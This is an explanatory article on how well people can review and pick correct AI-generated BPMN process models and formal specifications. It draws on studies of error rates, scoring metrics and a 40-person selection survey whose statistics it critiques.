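# Human review of AI-generated models: can domain experts pick the correct one from several candidates, and does modelling experience help?

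## What does it mean to choose the correct model from several candidates?

In human review of AI-generated models, a person decides whether a diagram, database query, program or formal specification drafted by a language model is correct. A language model is software, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. The reviewer may get one draft and accept it or send it back, or get several candidates for the same request and pick one.

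Such drafts are structured outputs, which are machine-generated artefacts with formal rules. A letter can be a little vague and still do its job, but a database query has one exact meaning, and small slips change it. For example, a query for invoices over 1,000 euros that uses "at least" instead of "more than" will also return invoices of exactly 1,000 euros, without an error message. Programmers can at least read the query, but process models raise the same problem for people who are not programmers.

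### Process models and BPMN

A process model is a diagram of the steps of a piece of work, their order and the decisions between them. Firms use process models to agree on how work runs, to look for improvements and to set up the software that passes work from one person to the next. The usual notation is Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), maintained by an industry consortium, the Object Management Group (OMG). OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) describes BPMN as the de facto standard, easy enough for the people who design and manage the work to use directly and precise enough to be translated into software.

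The full notation is large, but four elements cover most simple diagrams:

- A **task** is a rounded rectangle and stands for one piece of work.
- A **sequence flow** is an arrow and gives the order.
- An **exclusive gateway** is a diamond that poses a question with a fixed set of answers. Each case takes only one of the outgoing paths.
- A **parallel gateway** is a diamond with a plus sign. It starts all its outgoing paths at once without checking any condition. Where paths come back together, it waits for all of them before the work goes on.

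The standard, *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0*, explains how a diagram behaves with an imaginary token that enters at the start and travels along the arrows. An exclusive gateway sends the token down one outgoing path, while a parallel gateway puts a token on every outgoing path. To read a diagram correctly, a person has to trace the tokens mentally, using the mark inside each gateway's diamond to tell which type it is. An exclusive gateway may contain an X or be left blank, which a newcomer has no way of guessing.

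### Who knows the work and who reads the diagram

Drawing a process model has traditionally taken two people. The domain expert, such as an accounts clerk, nurse or warehouse supervisor, knows the work. The modeller knows the notation and has modelling experience, which is practice in reading and drawing models rather than knowledge of a particular job. The modeller interviews the domain expert, draws a diagram, explains it and corrects it. This is slow. *Conversational Process Modeling* (Klievtsova, Benzin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that capturing how work currently runs can take up to 60% of the time in a process management project.

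BPMN's designers wanted a notation "readily understandable by all business users", but it has fallen short of that in practice. Leopold, Mendling and Polyvyanyy (2016) write in *Supporting Process Model Validation through Natural Language Generation* that domain experts "often do not feel confident" judging whether a modeller's diagram is correct and complete, so the two sides go back to discussing the process in ordinary language. This is the premise of their work on turning diagrams into text, not something they measured, but it is plausible. A clerk recognises a box labelled "Pay invoice" at once, but is much less likely to see what the plus sign just before it commits the firm to. Domain experts also tend to think in individual cases ("last week's invoice from the printer"), while a diagram has to cover every case at once.

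Language models remove the modeller from this arrangement. Klievtsova and colleagues studied how far a chatbot could support or replace the modeller by producing the diagram from the domain expert's description of the work. They concluded that chatbots were in principle ready for this use, but that the domain expert should always check the result. The expert must therefore do more than describe work they know well. They must also check a diagram, which takes the skill that made a modeller necessary in the first place, and there may be no modeller present to explain symbols such as the plus sign.

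Later work is consistent with this. Four domain experts interviewed for *Instruction-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models for BPMN Model Generation* (2025) found most of the generated diagrams usable with minimal editing, but agreed that it was too early to fully replace manual modelling. *A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language* (2026) describes the field as shifting from whether software can generate process models to how people can validate and control them.

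### One invoice, three candidates

In a small example process, a clerk checks each incoming invoice. If the invoice exceeds 1,000 euros, a manager approves it. The clerk then pays and archives it.

Suppose a human modeller has drawn this process with the task "Check invoice" leading to an exclusive gateway. Invoices over 1,000 euros go through "Approve invoice", and the others skip it. The two paths meet at a second exclusive gateway, followed by "Pay invoice" and then "Archive invoice". This is the reference model, the human-made model that a study treats as its standard. It has eight arrows, including the one from the start symbol and the one to the end symbol.

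A language model now offers three candidates for the same description.

**Candidate A** is the same as the reference.

**Candidate B** uses smaller steps. It replaces "Check invoice" with "Match invoice to order" and "Verify amount", and "Pay invoice" with "Enter transfer" and "Release transfer". The manager still approves large invoices before any money moves.

**Candidate C** has every step and all its labels are right, but it allows the firm to pay a 5,000-euro invoice before the manager has seen it. After "Check invoice", a parallel gateway opens two branches. One contains the question about 1,000 euros and the manager's approval, and the other contains "Pay invoice". A second parallel gateway waits for both branches, and then the clerk archives the invoice.

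A and B are correct and C is wrong. A common way of scoring such diagrams gives a different ranking. Klievtsova and colleagues broke each diagram into its arrows, each with the element at either end, and counted how many a generated diagram had in common with the reference. Precision is the number of shared arrows divided by the number in the candidate. Recall is the number of shared arrows divided by the number in the reference. The same count for the invoice, with exact matches only, comes out like this:

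| Candidate | Arrows | Shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| B | 10 | 4 | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| C | 11 | 5 | 45% | 63% | No |

Diagram C, which releases the payment too early, scores higher than diagram B, which merely uses smaller steps. B loses credit for an arrow wherever it renames or splits a task, while C keeps the original labels and loses credit only for the arrows around the misplaced payment.

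### Matching the reference, being correct, being preferred

The same thing happens with real diagrams. Klievtsova and colleagues compared language models with two older benchmarks, one a human modeller and the other an automated system, on seven short process descriptions. Measured against the reference models, the human modeller's diagrams had a precision of only 38%, compared with 65% for the automated system's. Yet in a separate count of correct diagrams, the human modeller got all seven right and the automated system got four. The researchers attribute this to people adding steps that the text only implies and choosing their own level of detail, whereas the reference models followed the wording of the text closely.

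Klievtsova and colleagues assumed that the human modeller's diagrams were correct, so the seven out of seven is not a finding. The 38% precision is also doubtful. They report a Jaccard index (shared arrows divided by all distinct arrows in the two diagrams) of 47% for the same diagrams, and a Jaccard index can never be higher than precision, so one of the two figures must be wrong. But the modeller also scores below the automated system on recall and the Jaccard index, so the mismatch between resembling the reference and being correct does not depend on precision alone.

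The same researchers judged correctness by a rule that suits the invoice well. A diagram is correct if it captures the logic of the description. Extra, missing or substituted elements are allowed as long as they don't contradict it. By this rule, B is correct and C is incorrect.

Even that rule compares a diagram with a text, and the text may be incomplete. The invoice description omits what happens when the manager refuses. A and B leave it out too, so both are correct renderings of the description, but a clerk who has handled refusals would call them incomplete. Experiments rarely capture this kind of knowledge, because their participants usually know the process only from the written description.

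Good references are also scarce. Matei, Zhenirovskyy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions*, list differing modelling conventions and the "lack of reliable ground truth" among the obstacles in their field. After automatic checks and repairs, they could use 387 of 750 public BPMN diagrams as references. They then generated the descriptions from those diagrams, which guarantees a close fit between text and reference. The checks tested whether a diagram would execute, and Candidate C would also execute.

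Preference is a third matter, because two people can prefer different models without either being mistaken. An auditor may like B because it shows who releases the transfer, and a new employee may like A because it fits on half a page. When all the options are correct, as Klievtsova and colleagues intended in their survey of 40 people, a vote shows only which one the person prefers. Choosing C over A, however, is an error even if C is more pleasant to look at. The four experts' ratings of generated diagrams are also opinions about quality, and they can be favourable even when a diagram puts a payment on the wrong branch.

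### Errors that software finds and errors that people have to find

A syntactic error breaks the rules of the notation. If the two paths in Candidate A met at a parallel gateway instead of an exclusive one, the gateway would wait for a token from each path. Only one token would arrive, so no invoice would be paid. Specialists disagree about whether such a deadlock is strictly a syntactic error. Haisjackl, Soffer and colleagues (2016), in *How do humans inspect BPMN models*, count it as one and note that software can detect most syntactic errors automatically.

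A diagram with a semantic error is well formed but misrepresents either the work or the request. Haisjackl and colleagues counted both wrong and missing statements as semantic errors, and held that only a human could find them. Candidate C shows why a rule checker can't. BPMN allows paying and approving at the same time, and some firms may want to do that, so the error is visible only to someone who compares the diagram with what this firm does.

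Haisjackl and colleagues planted a similar fault in a diagram of a company that sells custom-mixed muesli, where a customer could pay more than once for the same order. They asked twelve people with at least two years of modelling experience to look for problems while thinking aloud. At most four noticed the repeated payment. The researchers could not test whether participants would notice missing steps, because the participants were not domain experts and could not have known what was missing.

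Studies that combine both kinds of error into one quality score can therefore mislead. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) measured them separately. Five consultants with several years of experience each drew nine processes, and language models worked from the same descriptions. The language models outscored the consultants in some areas of quality, but the consultants scored higher on semantic quality, with only about 0.52.

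Reviewers also make two kinds of error. Accepting C lets a false diagram into use, while rejecting B discards a sound one that somebody must then spend an afternoon redrawing. In a second diagram, about launching a new product, two participants in Haisjackl and colleagues' study wrongly marked the task "order booth displays" as superfluous because they didn't see what the displays were for.

A reviewer can get a high percentage of answers right without being able to tell correct drafts from incorrect ones. If 80 out of 100 drafts are correct, a reviewer who accepts every draft without looking scores 80% but misses all 20 incorrect ones.

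### Checking one, choosing among several, and guessing

Someone who checks a single draft has to compare it with the description, or with their own knowledge of the work, and decide whether it is correct. Someone who chooses among several can instead rely on comparing the candidates with each other, which may help them notice where the candidates differ. But if every candidate is wrong, a reviewer without a "none of these" option has to choose an incorrect model.

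To interpret a score for choosing the correct model, we need to compare it with the chance rate, which is the score expected from random guessing. The chance rate is 20% when one of five options is correct and 50% when one of two is correct, so a score of 40% is twice the chance rate in the first case but below it in the second. If the number of options varies between questions, the chance rate for the whole test is the average across questions. For example, a test with one two-option question and one five-option question has a chance rate of 35%.

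The baseline also depends on what counts as a hit. A person who picks blindly among the three invoice candidates has a 33% chance of choosing the one that matches the reference and a 67% chance of choosing a correct one. If half the people in a group chose A or B, the two correct candidates, a researcher who wrongly used the 33% baseline would think the group had beaten chance, when it had done worse than blind picking.

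Knowing that a machine made the draft can bias a reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, as when a clerk who knows that the manager signs first approves C because the software proposed it. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, as when the same clerk skims C because the last twenty drafts were fine.

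## How often are AI-generated models wrong, and where do the errors lie?

The earliest counts date from 2023, when Klievtsova and colleagues tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, on seven short process descriptions. They ran each description with three sets of instructions, which gave 21 diagrams per setting. A full BPMN file would have been too long for these language models, so the models wrote each diagram in Mermaid or Graphviz, two compact text formats. A person then marked each diagram correct or incorrect, using the same rule that makes Candidate B correct.

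GPT-4 got 17 of 21 diagrams right (81%) in Mermaid and 12 of 21 (57%) in Graphviz. GPT-3 got 7 at best. Errors depended heavily on the length of the description. GPT-4 never failed on the two shortest, of about 30 words each, while neither language model produced a correct diagram from the longest, at 162 words. Wording mattered too. Half the diagrams for one 39-word description with only three tasks were wrong, but after the researchers rewrote it more clearly, GPT-4 got it right all four times.

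The 81% did not hold on a second dataset of 21 descriptions. Using GPT-4, Mermaid and the two best sets of instructions, the researchers got 10 correct diagrams with one set and 8 with the other, or 43% overall. The same two sets had produced 12 correct diagrams out of 14 on the first dataset. The researchers had developed their instructions on that first dataset, and GPT-4 may have been trained on it. The marking also seems to have become stricter. In the first round, the researchers repaired syntax by hand and ignored missing merge gateways, but in the second they counted a diagram as correct only if it followed the BPMN standard.

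The two sets of instructions led to the same verdict, correct or incorrect, for only 11 of the 21 descriptions (52%). For the other ten, one diagram was correct and the other incorrect. At least one of the two was correct for 14 descriptions, a coverage of 67%, compared with 43% for a single diagram. This gain is useful only if a reviewer can tell which diagram is correct.

### Broken rules, gaps and misplaced steps

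Klievtsova and colleagues sorted the mistakes into three groups. Some diagrams broke the rules of the notation, for instance by putting an end symbol in the middle of the process or splitting the work with one type of gateway and merging it with another. Others had problems caused by an incomplete description, such as a branch that stopped abruptly or an example from the text turned into a task. The rest had tasks in the wrong order or decisions in the wrong place, for no reason that could be found in the description.

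The researchers found that better instructions and clearer descriptions can usually prevent broken rules and inherited gaps, but that misplaced steps are unpredictable and a person usually has to correct them. Candidate C from the invoice example has a misplaced step.

Valid syntax was also a poor guide to whether a diagram was correct. More than 70% of the Mermaid diagrams contained syntactic errors or surplus content, while the Graphviz diagrams were always well formed. But after the researchers fixed the syntax, more of the Mermaid diagrams than the Graphviz diagrams were correct.

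### Diagrams that run

Developers have since found ways to prevent rule violations in the finished diagram. Kourani, Berti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models on business process modeling*, had 16 language models write in an intermediate language that rules out deadlocks and unreachable steps, then converted the result to standard notation. The resulting diagrams can still get the behaviour of the process wrong, so the researchers scored behaviour. For each of 20 processes, they generated every sequence of steps that the reference model allows, with loops running at most twice. Fitness measures how much of this behaviour the generated diagram can reproduce. Precision (not the arrow count of the same name) measures how little it permits beyond that. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

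Candidate C would score highly on this test even though it lets the firm pay a 5,000-euro invoice that no manager has approved. The reference allows two sequences: check, approve, pay and archive for large invoices, and check, pay and archive for the rest. Candidate C can reproduce both, so its fitness is perfect. It loses points only because it also permits approval after payment. Of the ten next steps it permits along the two sequences, nine also occur in them, so its precision is 90% and its overall score is about 95%.

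Matei and colleagues built a system that runs each generated diagram in software that executes process models, and sends any errors back to the language model for repair. In their April 2026 results, GPT-4o produced a working diagram for 353 of 387 descriptions and Gemini 2.5 Pro for all 387. But only about 50 of Gemini's diagrams, or 13%, matched the reference apart from small differences in naming.

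The other 337 are not necessarily wrong, but there is reason to suspect some of them. Where a description lacked detail, the language models added their own elements. The researchers also did not check the logic of the gateway conditions, such as the 1,000-euro rule in the invoice example. A diagram that sent the small invoices to the manager and let the large ones through would still run without an error.

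### Language models against five consultants

*Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, from January 2026, introduced BEF4LLM, a framework of 39 automatic measures. One checks whether the file is valid. Sixteen cover syntactic quality, such as whether every gateway that splits the work has a matching one that joins it. Fifteen cover pragmatic quality, meaning how easily a person could read the diagram, which they estimate from its size and complexity. The last seven cover semantic quality.

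The researchers gave eleven open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) the same nine German descriptions that the five consultants had turned into 45 diagrams. Four models beat the consultants' syntactic score of 0.88, and ten beat their pragmatic score of 0.74. The pragmatic result is less impressive because smaller diagrams score higher, and a diagram can be small because it leaves things out.

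Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, scored 0.50 on semantic quality, close to the consultants' 0.52, and the other language models scored between 0.23 and 0.49. The score is the average of seven measures of similarity to a single reference model. Three compare the labels, two compare the diagram's structure and two compare the order in which things can happen. A score of 0.52 therefore does not mean that half of what the consultants drew was wrong. Candidate B would lose points on most of these measures. With only nine descriptions, the gap between 0.52 and 0.50 is too small to show who was better.

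The difference in consistency was clearer. The consultants' diagrams were fairly even in quality, while the language models' often varied widely. Some language models produced very different diagrams from the same description on repeated runs, so one good draft is weak evidence that the next will be good.

The BEF4LLM researchers summarise two studies in which human experts assessed BPMNGen, a tool that drafts process models in conversation. In one, the experts found the generated diagrams as easy to understand as hand-made ones. In the other, they chose the more suitable of a generated and a hand-made diagram. The generated diagrams did at least as well for small processes but worse for complex ones, which fits what Klievtsova and colleagues had seen with long descriptions. The experts may have chosen partly by taste, but unlike a similarity score, they don't penalise a diagram just for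 using different words.

### When the usual process replaces the actual one

Language models learn from large amounts of text about ordinary business processes, so they can make mistakes when a firm does things differently. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) wrote three descriptions of each of four common processes. One was normal, one ran in reverse, and one kept the structure but shuffled the task names. In the reversed sales process, the firm begins by confirming the order and ends by receiving the customer's enquiry. Ten language models drew diagrams from these texts, and the researchers scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it was closer to the process in the text or to the normal one.

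With the shuffled complaint process, Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagram had a similarity of 0.80 to the normal process and only 0.12 to the one in the text. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.58 and 0.12. The researchers then added an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely on the text. With it, o3's similarity to the normal process fell to 0.00 and its similarity to the one in the text rose to 0.64. Gemini's diagram still resembled the normal process more, at 0.58 against 0.12. But both language models reproduced the reversed complaint process perfectly, even without the extra instruction.

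Few firms run their processes backwards, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error rate in everyday work. They matter because the errors lean towards the usual order of steps. Suppose a firm pays its trusted suppliers first and has the manager approve the invoices afterwards. If a language model puts the approval first, the diagram is well formed and sensible but wrong about this firm, and a reviewer with only a general knowledge of accounting would see nothing odd in it.

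### Specifications that repeat the program's mistake

Formal specifications allow a similar test with newer language models. A formal specification states exactly what a program must do, and software called a verifier tries to prove that the program does it. If the specification matches the original requirement but the program is faulty, the proof should fail.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty programs and their written requirements, without saying that the programs were faulty. In the October 2026 results, 81% of GPT-5.5's specifications were syntactically valid, but only 26% of the programs had one that was also consistent with the requirement. The second figure was 25% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 24% for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

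The true share of faithful GPT-5.5 specifications is probably higher than 26%. The researchers classified the specifications automatically by running test cases, which left 303 unclassified. If all 303 were faithful, the share would be 60%. In a sample of 50 GPT-5.5 specifications, people judged 15 to be correct, while the automatic procedure found only 7. The researchers also switched off the language models' thinking mode, which may have lowered the results.

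The most dangerous outcome, in which a faulty program would be certified as correct, was rarer. For 33 of the 903 faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the verifier then proved. In 27 of these cases, the specification described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. The other six specifications were too loose to catch the fault. GPT-5.4-mini produced 83 such false assurances.

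Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, conclude that the main problem is a different one, invalid syntax, and that specifications with valid syntax often describe the right behaviour. They had six language models write specifications for 164 fairly simple programming tasks, using the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 78% of its specifications syntactically valid and 28% passing every test.

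A low pass rate in this test is weak evidence that the specifications have the wrong meaning. A specification passed only if Gemini could construct a formal proof for every test case. Gemini managed this for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts and 28% of its own, so many of the specifications that failed may have been correct.

### Are the remaining errors the ones software misses?

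Language models' raw output still often is invalid or fails to compile, so the remaining errors are not mostly semantic ones that look plausible. On BEF4LLM's main test of 105 descriptions, the share of valid files ranged from 31% to 97% across the eleven language models. In Yang and colleagues' test, more than a fifth of the best language model's specifications did not compile.

The inference is much stronger for drafts that have already been through an automatic check, as any sensible system would arrange. Matei and colleagues' software caught every diagram that didn't run, so a reviewer would only have seen ones that did. Comparing weaker and stronger language models within the same test also supports it:

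| Test | Language models | Valid form | Agreement in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEF4LLM, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B | 71% to 97% | 0.54 to 0.57 (similarity) |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 15% to 67% | 4% to 15% (passed all tests) |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5 | 54% to 81% | 25% to 26% (consistent with requirement) |

Form improves a great deal in every row, but meaning hardly changes in the first and last. Meaning appears to improve from GPT-4o to GPT-5 only because more of the specifications compile. Among those that compile, the share passing every test did not improve, going from 7 of 24 (29%) to 25 of 110 (23%). Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better, with 46 of 128 (36%), so progress on meaning is possible.

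"Mostly" is still a guess, because none of these studies counted the errors that remain after checking by type, or tested whether they look plausible to a reviewer. Errors that replace the actual process with the usual one are likely to look plausible, but a misplaced decision can be obvious.

The figures for process models are also getting old. The newest language models in the diagram tests date from mid-2025. Their successors probably make fewer mistakes, at least on short, clear descriptions, but how many fewer is unknown.

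## What happened when people were asked to pick the best process model?

When a language model draws several diagrams, at least one is more likely to be correct, but someone still has to pick it. Klievtsova and colleagues asked 40 people to make this kind of choice in an anonymous survey. Most answers favoured a generated diagram over the human-made reference. The researchers concluded that people do not easily pick out the reference, and that modelling experience does not necessarily help.

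The survey gives some evidence of which diagrams people prefer, though less than its headline figures suggest. It doesn't show whether people can choose the correct model, because the researchers had removed the incorrect diagrams beforehand.

### How the survey worked

The 40 participants were students and professionals, and 29 had programmed for more than three years. About 60% knew a graphical modelling language such as BPMN. Four-fifths of those either had more than three years of modelling experience or had used such a language in class and industry projects, which makes about 19 confident modellers, roughly half the sample. The survey recorded what people knew about programming and modelling but not whether any of them had done the work in the descriptions, so it provides little evidence about domain experts.

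Each participant read five process descriptions of 39 to 162 words. Below each description were two to five diagrams. One was always the reference, and language models had generated the others. Participants picked the diagram they thought best matched the description. They could also suggest their own model, which the researchers recorded as "other", or answer "I don't know".

Klievtsova, Mangler and colleagues drew the reference themselves from a public dataset in which people had marked the activities, decisions and links in each text. *How Can Generative AI Empower Domain Experts in Creating Process Models?* explains that they did not use an existing set of human-made diagrams because many had been translated from other notations without an expert checking them, and because human modellers often depart from the text. The survey therefore compared generated diagrams with a close transcription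 of the text, so it cannot show how the generated diagrams would fare against a good modeller's best work.

The survey used five of the seven descriptions from the researchers' earlier tests. It left out the two shortest because every correct diagram generated from them was identical to the reference, so there was nothing to choose between. This was sensible, but it means the survey covered only descriptions for which correct diagrams can differ.

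Participants also chose what information they would give a language model along with a process description, and rated how well they understood the instructions for the Mermaid and Graphviz formats. Only 26 people rated those instructions, and 17 of them found Mermaid easier. These questions have little bearing on the choice of diagrams, but they made the survey longer, and the researchers warn that its length and complexity may have led to rushed or incomplete answers.

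### What people chose

Participants chose the reference in 19% of responses and a generated diagram in 69%. The remaining 12% were presumably "other", since the researchers had already removed the "I don't know" answers.

The excluded responses made up about 10% of the total, or around 20 of 200. They came mostly from people who gave the same answer to all or most of the questions, which the researchers attributed to limited experience, low motivation or lack of time. Excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to compare preferences. In a test of ability, it would inflate the group's score by removing some of the people who couldn't choose.

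Elsewhere, the researchers report that about 60% of responses in every experience group chose generated diagrams. Those figures can't average 69%, and the researchers don't explain the gap. The group figures may be lower because they still include the "I don't know" answers. If those are 10% of all responses, 69% of the rest is 62% of the total, which is close to 60%.

### How blind choice would have scored

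The reference's score of 19% is low partly because each question had only one reference and up to four generated diagrams. Someone picking at random would have chosen the reference 50% of the time on a question with two diagrams and 20% of the time on one with five.

Among responses that picked one of the diagrams on offer, rather than suggesting a new model, about 22% chose the reference and 78% chose a generated diagram. If at least one question had two diagrams and at least one had five, random choice would have picked the reference between 26% and 44% of the time, averaged over the five questions.

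People therefore picked the generated diagrams more often than expected from their share of the candidates, by somewhere between 4 and 22 percentage points. A 22-point difference would be a clear preference, but a 4-point difference could easily be luck in a group of 40.

A calculation for a single question shows how much the number of options matters. Suppose 32 people each pick a diagram and 7 choose the reference, the same proportion as in the survey overall. A chi-squared test measures how far these counts are from those we would expect if everyone chose blindly. For each kind of answer, it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, then divides by the expected count. The test value is the sum of the results. With two kinds of answer, blind choices would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

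| Diagrams on offer | Reference picks expected from blind choice | Actual reference picks | Test value | Distinguishable from blind choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 10.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 10.7 | 7 | 1.9 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 | No |
| 5 | 6.4 | 7 | 0.1 | No |

If 7 of 32 people pick one diagram when there are only two, that is strong evidence of a preference for the other, because random choice would give each about 16 votes. With five diagrams, random choice would give each about 6, so 7 votes for one of them is no evidence of a preference.

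### A test that was almost certain to succeed

Klievtsova and colleagues also used a chi-squared test, but they compared the responses with an assumed split rather than with blind choice. Their null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, was that 80% of people would choose the reference, 15% a generated diagram and 5% something else. For every description, they reported a highly significant difference from this split.

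The researchers assumed the 80% figure to express the idea that most people prefer the human-made diagram. They give no evidence for the figure, and it is hard to see why four out of five people should agree on one diagram when all the alternatives are correct too.

With 40 responses to a question, the null hypothesis predicts 32 for the reference, 6 for the generated diagrams and 2 for "other". The survey's overall split corresponds to roughly 8, 27 and 5, which gives a test value of 96 against a significance threshold of 5.99. But if all 40 people had chosen between two diagrams without looking at them and split 20 to 20, the test value would be 39, which is also highly significant.

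A smaller technical problem is that the researchers cite a rule that no expected count should fall below 5, yet their expected count for "other" is 2, and slightly less once the "I don't know" answers are removed. This makes the exact probabilities unreliable, but it hardly affects the conclusion because the values are so far above the threshold. The responses do contradict the 80/15/5 split, although that was a weak claim to disprove.

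### There was no wrong diagram to choose

The bigger problem is that the researchers offered only diagrams they considered correct and complete, so the survey doesn't show whether participants could recognise an incorrect one. In the invoice example, this would be like asking them to choose between Candidates A and B after removing Candidate C, which makes the payment too early.

Someone who picks B over A has made no mistake. Yet the researchers write that only 19% of responses "correctly recognise the standard model", as if the other answers were incorrect. They also describe the aim of the survey as finding out whether generated diagrams could pass for a human modeller's work. That makes three separate questions:

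- Which diagram fits the description best?
- Which diagram did a person draw?
- Which diagram is correct?

Participants chose the diagram they thought was best. Their choices can't be scored as attempts to identify which diagram a machine drew, because a person may well think that the machine's diagram is better. They also can't be scored as attempts to pick the correct diagram, because every option was supposed to be correct. Selection accuracy, the share of cases in which a reviewer picks a correct candidate when there is one, would therefore have been 100% whichever diagrams they picked.

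The researchers conclude that a ground-truth model is "not easily selected" from a set of generated ones. The survey supports this only in the narrow sense that people often did not choose the diagram the researchers had labelled as the standard. This result doesn't show that people had trouble telling correct diagrams from incorrect ones.

If people had been unable to tell the reference from the other diagrams, they should have chosen it at close to the chance rate. They chose it less often, which suggests that at least some of them saw a difference and liked another diagram better. They may have preferred its labels, layout or level of detail, but the researchers report no reasons.

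The researchers warn that the quality of a generated diagram may still vary after a domain expert has checked it, because the reference is hard to select. Klievtsova and colleagues repeat the warning in their conference paper. It may well be right, but the survey can't support it as far as correctness is concerned, because participants chose only among correct diagrams. In a firm, nobody has removed the incorrect ones before the expert sees them.

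The researchers had enough incorrect diagrams for a harder test. They took the survey's diagrams from their generation tests, in which they had marked 42 of 84 diagrams from GPT-3 and GPT-4 as incorrect. If they had included one of these in each question, the survey could have measured how often the 40 participants chose an incorrect diagram.

### How sure can we be that the options were correct?

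All of this assumes that the check before the survey caught every faulty diagram. In their conference paper, Klievtsova and colleagues acknowledge that a modelling expert's judgement of correctness depends heavily on the expert's background and can be subjective. If a faulty diagram got through, some of the people who chose it made a real error, but the survey data can't show how many.

The marking also allowed missing merge gateways, because human modellers often leave them out too. A stricter participant might have rejected such a diagram even though it was marked as correct.

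The survey included the longest description, even though the language models had failed on it every time in the main test. The researchers probably used later diagrams. After they rewrote the description more clearly, GPT-4 drew four new diagrams, two of which were correct. But the researchers do not say whether they showed these diagrams, or whether participants read the original text or the clearer version. The reference follows the original wording, so if participants read the clearer version, a diagram drawn from it might have looked like a better match simply because it was based on the text they had read.

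Other researchers should be able to settle this. According to its description, the project's public repository, *convermod*, posted by com-pot-93, contains the generated diagrams and the anonymous survey data. With the number of options per question and each person's answers, they could also replace the 80/15/5 assumption with a proper comparison against random guessing.

### Did modelling experience change the choice?

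Klievtsova and colleagues expected experienced modellers to choose the reference or suggest a model of their own, and less experienced people to go for the generated diagrams. They sorted participants into five levels:

1. no experience
2. learned in class or from a book
3. used on a class project
4. used on one project in industry
5. used on several projects in industry

The paper calls this programming experience at one point, but that is probably a slip, because the rest of the analysis refers to modelling experience. If programming experience was the intended term, the difference would be serious, because far more of the participants were experienced programmers than experienced modellers.

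The researchers then used two tests, Pearson's chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, to check whether experience and choice were related. Each gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this uneven if there were no relationship. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Fisher's exact test suits a survey of this size better because it calculates the probability directly, while Pearson's test uses an approximation that is less accurate when the counts are small.

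| Description | Fisher | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 39 words, 3 tasks | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| 71 words, 7 tasks | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| 83 words, 7 tasks | 0.336 | 0.292 |
| 100 words, 10 tasks | 0.387 | 0.306 |
| 162 words, 11 tasks | 0.129 | 0.179 |
| All five together | 0.044 | 0.054 |

Fisher's test showed no significant link between experience and choice for four of the five descriptions. The fifth had a p-value of 0.030, which is not very convincing because five tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive, even if experience makes no difference. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.01, below the 0.030 found here.

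When the researchers combined all the answers, the two tests gave p-values of 0.044 and 0.054. Both are close to the 0.05 significance threshold, so the results don't really disagree even though they fall on opposite sides of it.

Both are also probably too low, because the tests treat every answer as independent even though each participant could give up to five. Someone who dislikes the style of all the diagrams will suggest their own model each time, and the combined test counts this one person's taste as five separate pieces of evidence. The whole survey had only about 22 "other" answers, so as few as five people could have given all of them.

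### What the experienced modellers did differently

In the borderline result, people with no modelling experience, or with experience only from their studies, chose the reference more often than people who had modelled in industry, which was not the pattern the researchers had expected. People in the industry group were more likely to suggest their own model than to choose the reference. Generated diagrams received about 60% of the answers in all five groups, so experience seems to have affected only how the remaining answers were divided.

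Novices picked the reference more often than professionals did, but it would be strange to conclude that they were better reviewers. An experienced modeller may have skilfully rejected every diagram because of a flaw that others missed, or may just have been in the habit of drawing things another way. The survey records both as "other", so it can't distinguish between them.

*Conversational Process Model Redesign* (Klievtsova, Kampik and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey in which ten users asked for changes to process models in their own words. None of them asked simply to insert or delete a step. They often asked for a loop, for steps to run in parallel or for a different condition at a decision, and also for tasks to be split into smaller ones. Splitting "Pay invoice" into two tasks changes only the level of detail, whereas changing the condition from 1,000 to 5,000 euros changes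 which invoices the manager sees. We can't tell whether the professionals in the selection survey were better reviewers without knowing which kind of change they had in mind.

### Why "no significant link" is weak evidence

The researchers correctly say that most of their tests do not provide enough evidence of a link between experience and choice. They then restate this as the two being considered independent, which goes too far because a small survey can easily miss a real difference.

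Five levels of experience and three kinds of answer make 15 combinations, so about 36 usable answers per question leave between two and three per combination on average. Suppose there were eight people at each level, and two novices suggested their own model compared with four of the most experienced modellers. The experienced group would be twice as likely to do so, but Fisher's test on those two groups would give a p-value of about 0.61, which is far from significant.

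The researchers urge caution because of the small sample, and point out that half the respondents had little or no familiarity with the subject. They also mention that people may have misunderstood questions or given the answers they thought were expected. They are less careful when they conclude that people's "selection ability" does not necessarily depend on modelling experience, since the survey never measured an ability. Even with 4,000 participants, it could only have shown whether experience changes which correct diagram people prefer, not whether it helps them avoid an incorrect one.

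### A later chapter by the same researchers

The same five researchers later published *Process Modeler vs. Chatbot* in the conference volume *Process Mining Workshops* (2025), edited by Delgado and Slaats. The chapter comes from an October 2024 workshop on generative AI, one of ten workshops with peer-reviewed papers.

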